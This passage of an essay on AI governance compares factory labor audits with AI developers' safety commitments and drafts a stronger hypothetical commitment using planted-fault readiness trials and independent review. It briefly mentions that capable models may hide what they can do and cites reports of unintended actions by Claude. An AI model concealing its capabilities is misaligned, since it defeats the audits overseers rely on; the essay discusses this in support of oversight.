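Others could supply the missing threat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy and that insurers charge companies less if they follow certain safety practices. Lawfare published a proposal for an industry body like those that oversee US stockbrokers, which can fine, suspend or permanently bar their members. *Corporate campaigns work* recommends pressure campaigns modeled on those for animal welfare. Similar campaigns raised wages at Indonesian factories.

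Competition works against all of these. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* argues that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later and loses customers. The factories in one sourcing agent's records at least received a small reward for complying.

Factories and AI developers also differ in what they know how to do. Factory managers know how to unblock a fire exit, and engineers know how to strengthen a column, but nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a capable model is hiding what it can do. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. They consider the top two infeasible for now, including the highest, at which auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. A penalty can make a factory manager buy sprinklers, but when the required method does not exist, it may instead encourage a developer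 to define success more loosely.

It is unwise to promise to solve problems of this kind by a certain date. A developer can still promise not to go ahead until it has a solution, because keeping that promise takes restraint and doesn't depend on discovering anything.

There are also too few AI developers for the statistical methods used in the factory studies, some of which covered thousands of suppliers. Suppose researchers could randomly divide the twelve developers with frameworks into two groups of six and give one group a new kind of oversight. A simple comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if it was at least about 1.8 standard deviations. The program in Boudreau's trial improved compliance by 0.22 standard deviations. Researchers could get more data by comparing teams or models within a company, but these share the same leaders, so researchers would learn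 little about the effect of leadership.

Factory violations are frequent, with several in an average audit. The harms that AI developers fear most may be rare and severe. If each of twelve developers had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others, the chance of five years without one would be

0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

A clean record would be more likely than not, even though the danger would be far greater than most people would accept. Five clean years at twelve companies could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 5% per company per year.

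Factories had severe harms too, and audits were bad at detecting them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Who audits the auditor*, none of 28 audits at the Malaysian glove maker Top Glove detected signs of forced labor, despite workers' accounts of exploitation. The Accord showed that brands could learn from a disaster, but it came only after Rana Plaza had collapsed. AI developers would have to learn more from near misses, a practice that Brundage and colleagues recommend adopting from safety engineering. Anthropic's reports of unintended actions by Claude are useful for this.

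### What would a better commitment contain?

If the factory lessons carry over, a safety commitment needs more than an exact deadline. It should specify the resources for the work, require a test of whether the developer is ready before the deadline, state what happens if the developer fails, and provide for an outside check that the developer neither chooses nor pays for.

Parts of this list have precedents. In *Lessons Learnt from the Bangladesh Accord*, Saage-Maaß and Korn (2021) credit the Accord's success to its governance, penalties, openness and independent complaints system for workers. They call mandatory arbitration the key to enforcement. For AI, *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes a defined standard, an independent audit before release, a regulator that can block release, and incident reports afterward. The argument for naming resources and testing readiness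 comes from the factory studies of capacity.

Anthropic's 30-day promise to publish an analysis of unusually risky internal models is a good one to rewrite. With invented numbers, a stronger version might read:

> We will use a new frontier model only for safety testing until our safety team has finished its risk tests. The team will have 12 full-time testers, 5% of our research computing power and at least 30 days. Two months before training ends, an outside reviewer will give the team ten altered copies of an older model, each with a different hidden fault. If the team finds fewer than nine of the faults, we will not begin other internal use of the new model until the team passes a second trial. If the new model may pose much greater risks than any we have analyzed publicly, we will publish our analysis before we begin other internal use. If we break any of these terms, we will stop using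 the model within 24 hours and announce the breach. The regulator will choose the reviewer, pay them from a fee on all large developers, and publish their findings.

Under the new version, a slow decision about a model's risks delays the company's use of the model, whereas under the original it delayed the duty to publish.

The trial with hidden faults would be a reasonable measure of readiness. A team that finds each fault 95% of the time, independently of the others, has about a 91% chance of finding at least nine of ten, compared with about 15% for a team that finds each one 70% of the time.

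| Part of the commitment | Factory finding behind it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff, computing power and time | Only better-managed factories improved in Boudreau's trial | The company could assign its least experienced testers |
| Trial with hidden faults | Many Accord factories had exact repair deadlines they could not meet | A real danger may not resemble the planted faults |
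| Automatic stop | Failing grades at Gap had a clear effect only once orders were at risk | The company has to stop itself unless a regulator can make it |
| Reviewer paid from a common fund | Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid | Few people are qualified to do the review |

The new version would also have drawbacks. Safety researchers could use the model for testing but not for their other work, such as building better monitoring. Competitors without such a rule would gain at least a month. And "much greater risks" is still vague, because nobody has a good number to put in its place.

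A company also cannot write the last sentence alone, because it cannot give a regulator new duties, though a law could. Developers could also sign a contract with one another and pay into a common fund, as the brands did under the Accord. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators and industry levies as possible sources of money for audits, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on which works best. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, so a mandatory review of every model might be impossible at first.

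Making reviewers liable for careless work could strengthen their checks. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audit reform options towards auditor liability and multi-stakeholder oversight* reports that the retailer KiK put liability terms in its contracts with auditors after the factory disasters in Pakistan and Bangladesh, but that such terms may also help a brand escape responsibility. An AI developer could use them the same way.

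### Should rules be exact while the science is changing?

Exact rules make failures visible. Anthropic had promised to test at a fixed interval, so it could report that one round of tests was three days late. If it had promised to test "regularly," it would have had nothing to report. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) summarizes research that found AI principles easy to write but hard to uphold, often because companies had not tied them to specific practices. Brundage and colleagues say that outside groups do little real verification, partly because developers' claims are too vague to verify. Their example of a trivial claim is "we thought about safety before deploying this system," which nearly any company could truthfully say.

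Exact rules also help auditors agree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. They recommend that AI auditors ask narrow questions. An auditor may be unable to determine whether an advertising platform is biased, but can determine whether it violates a particular part of US housing law. A regulator or arbitrator needs the same clarity to enforce a promise. Wildeford adds in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that when a practice works voluntarily, lawmakers have evidence that they can safely require it.

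The argument for discretion is that an exact rule may come to measure the wrong thing as AI changes. Early AI regulations covered models based on the computing power used in their initial training. Brundage and colleagues explain that later stages of training and the computing power a model uses while answering have since become more important. That measure is still easy to check, but it is now a worse guide to what a model can do. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that static standards cannot deal with AI's risks and calls for a permanent body to keep revising them. Lindsey (2026), in *Historical Lessons for AI Regulation*, also favors adaptive rules, along with more technical expertise and balanced oversight.

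Some writers would leave most of the revising to industry. The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance* (2025) argues that companies can change their policies quickly, while governments often leave failed rules in place. Mueller (2026) considers voluntary standards that companies and other groups develop together the most promising "second-best" option when ideal regulation is out of reach. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* grants that the case for letting developers lead was reasonable, because they understood their systems best and regulation could not keep up.

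Being able to change rules quickly is an advantage, but it also lets a company weaken them quickly. Anthropic used its discretion to replace outdated tests, which was sensible, but also to narrow its promise to delay dangerous models. Outsiders may find it hard to tell these kinds of change apart, especially if the company makes both at once.

A framework could fix who must act, by when and with what consequence, but let the testers choose the tests. To prevent misuse of that freedom, the company could agree not to loosen any rule for a model already in training, and to let the outside reviewer approve later changes. The 2013 Accord combined fixed rules with discretion in much the same way, but its Safety Inspector was independent and had little to gain from a lenient decision. An AI developer that chooses its own tests has more to gain from leniency because it also wants to release the model.
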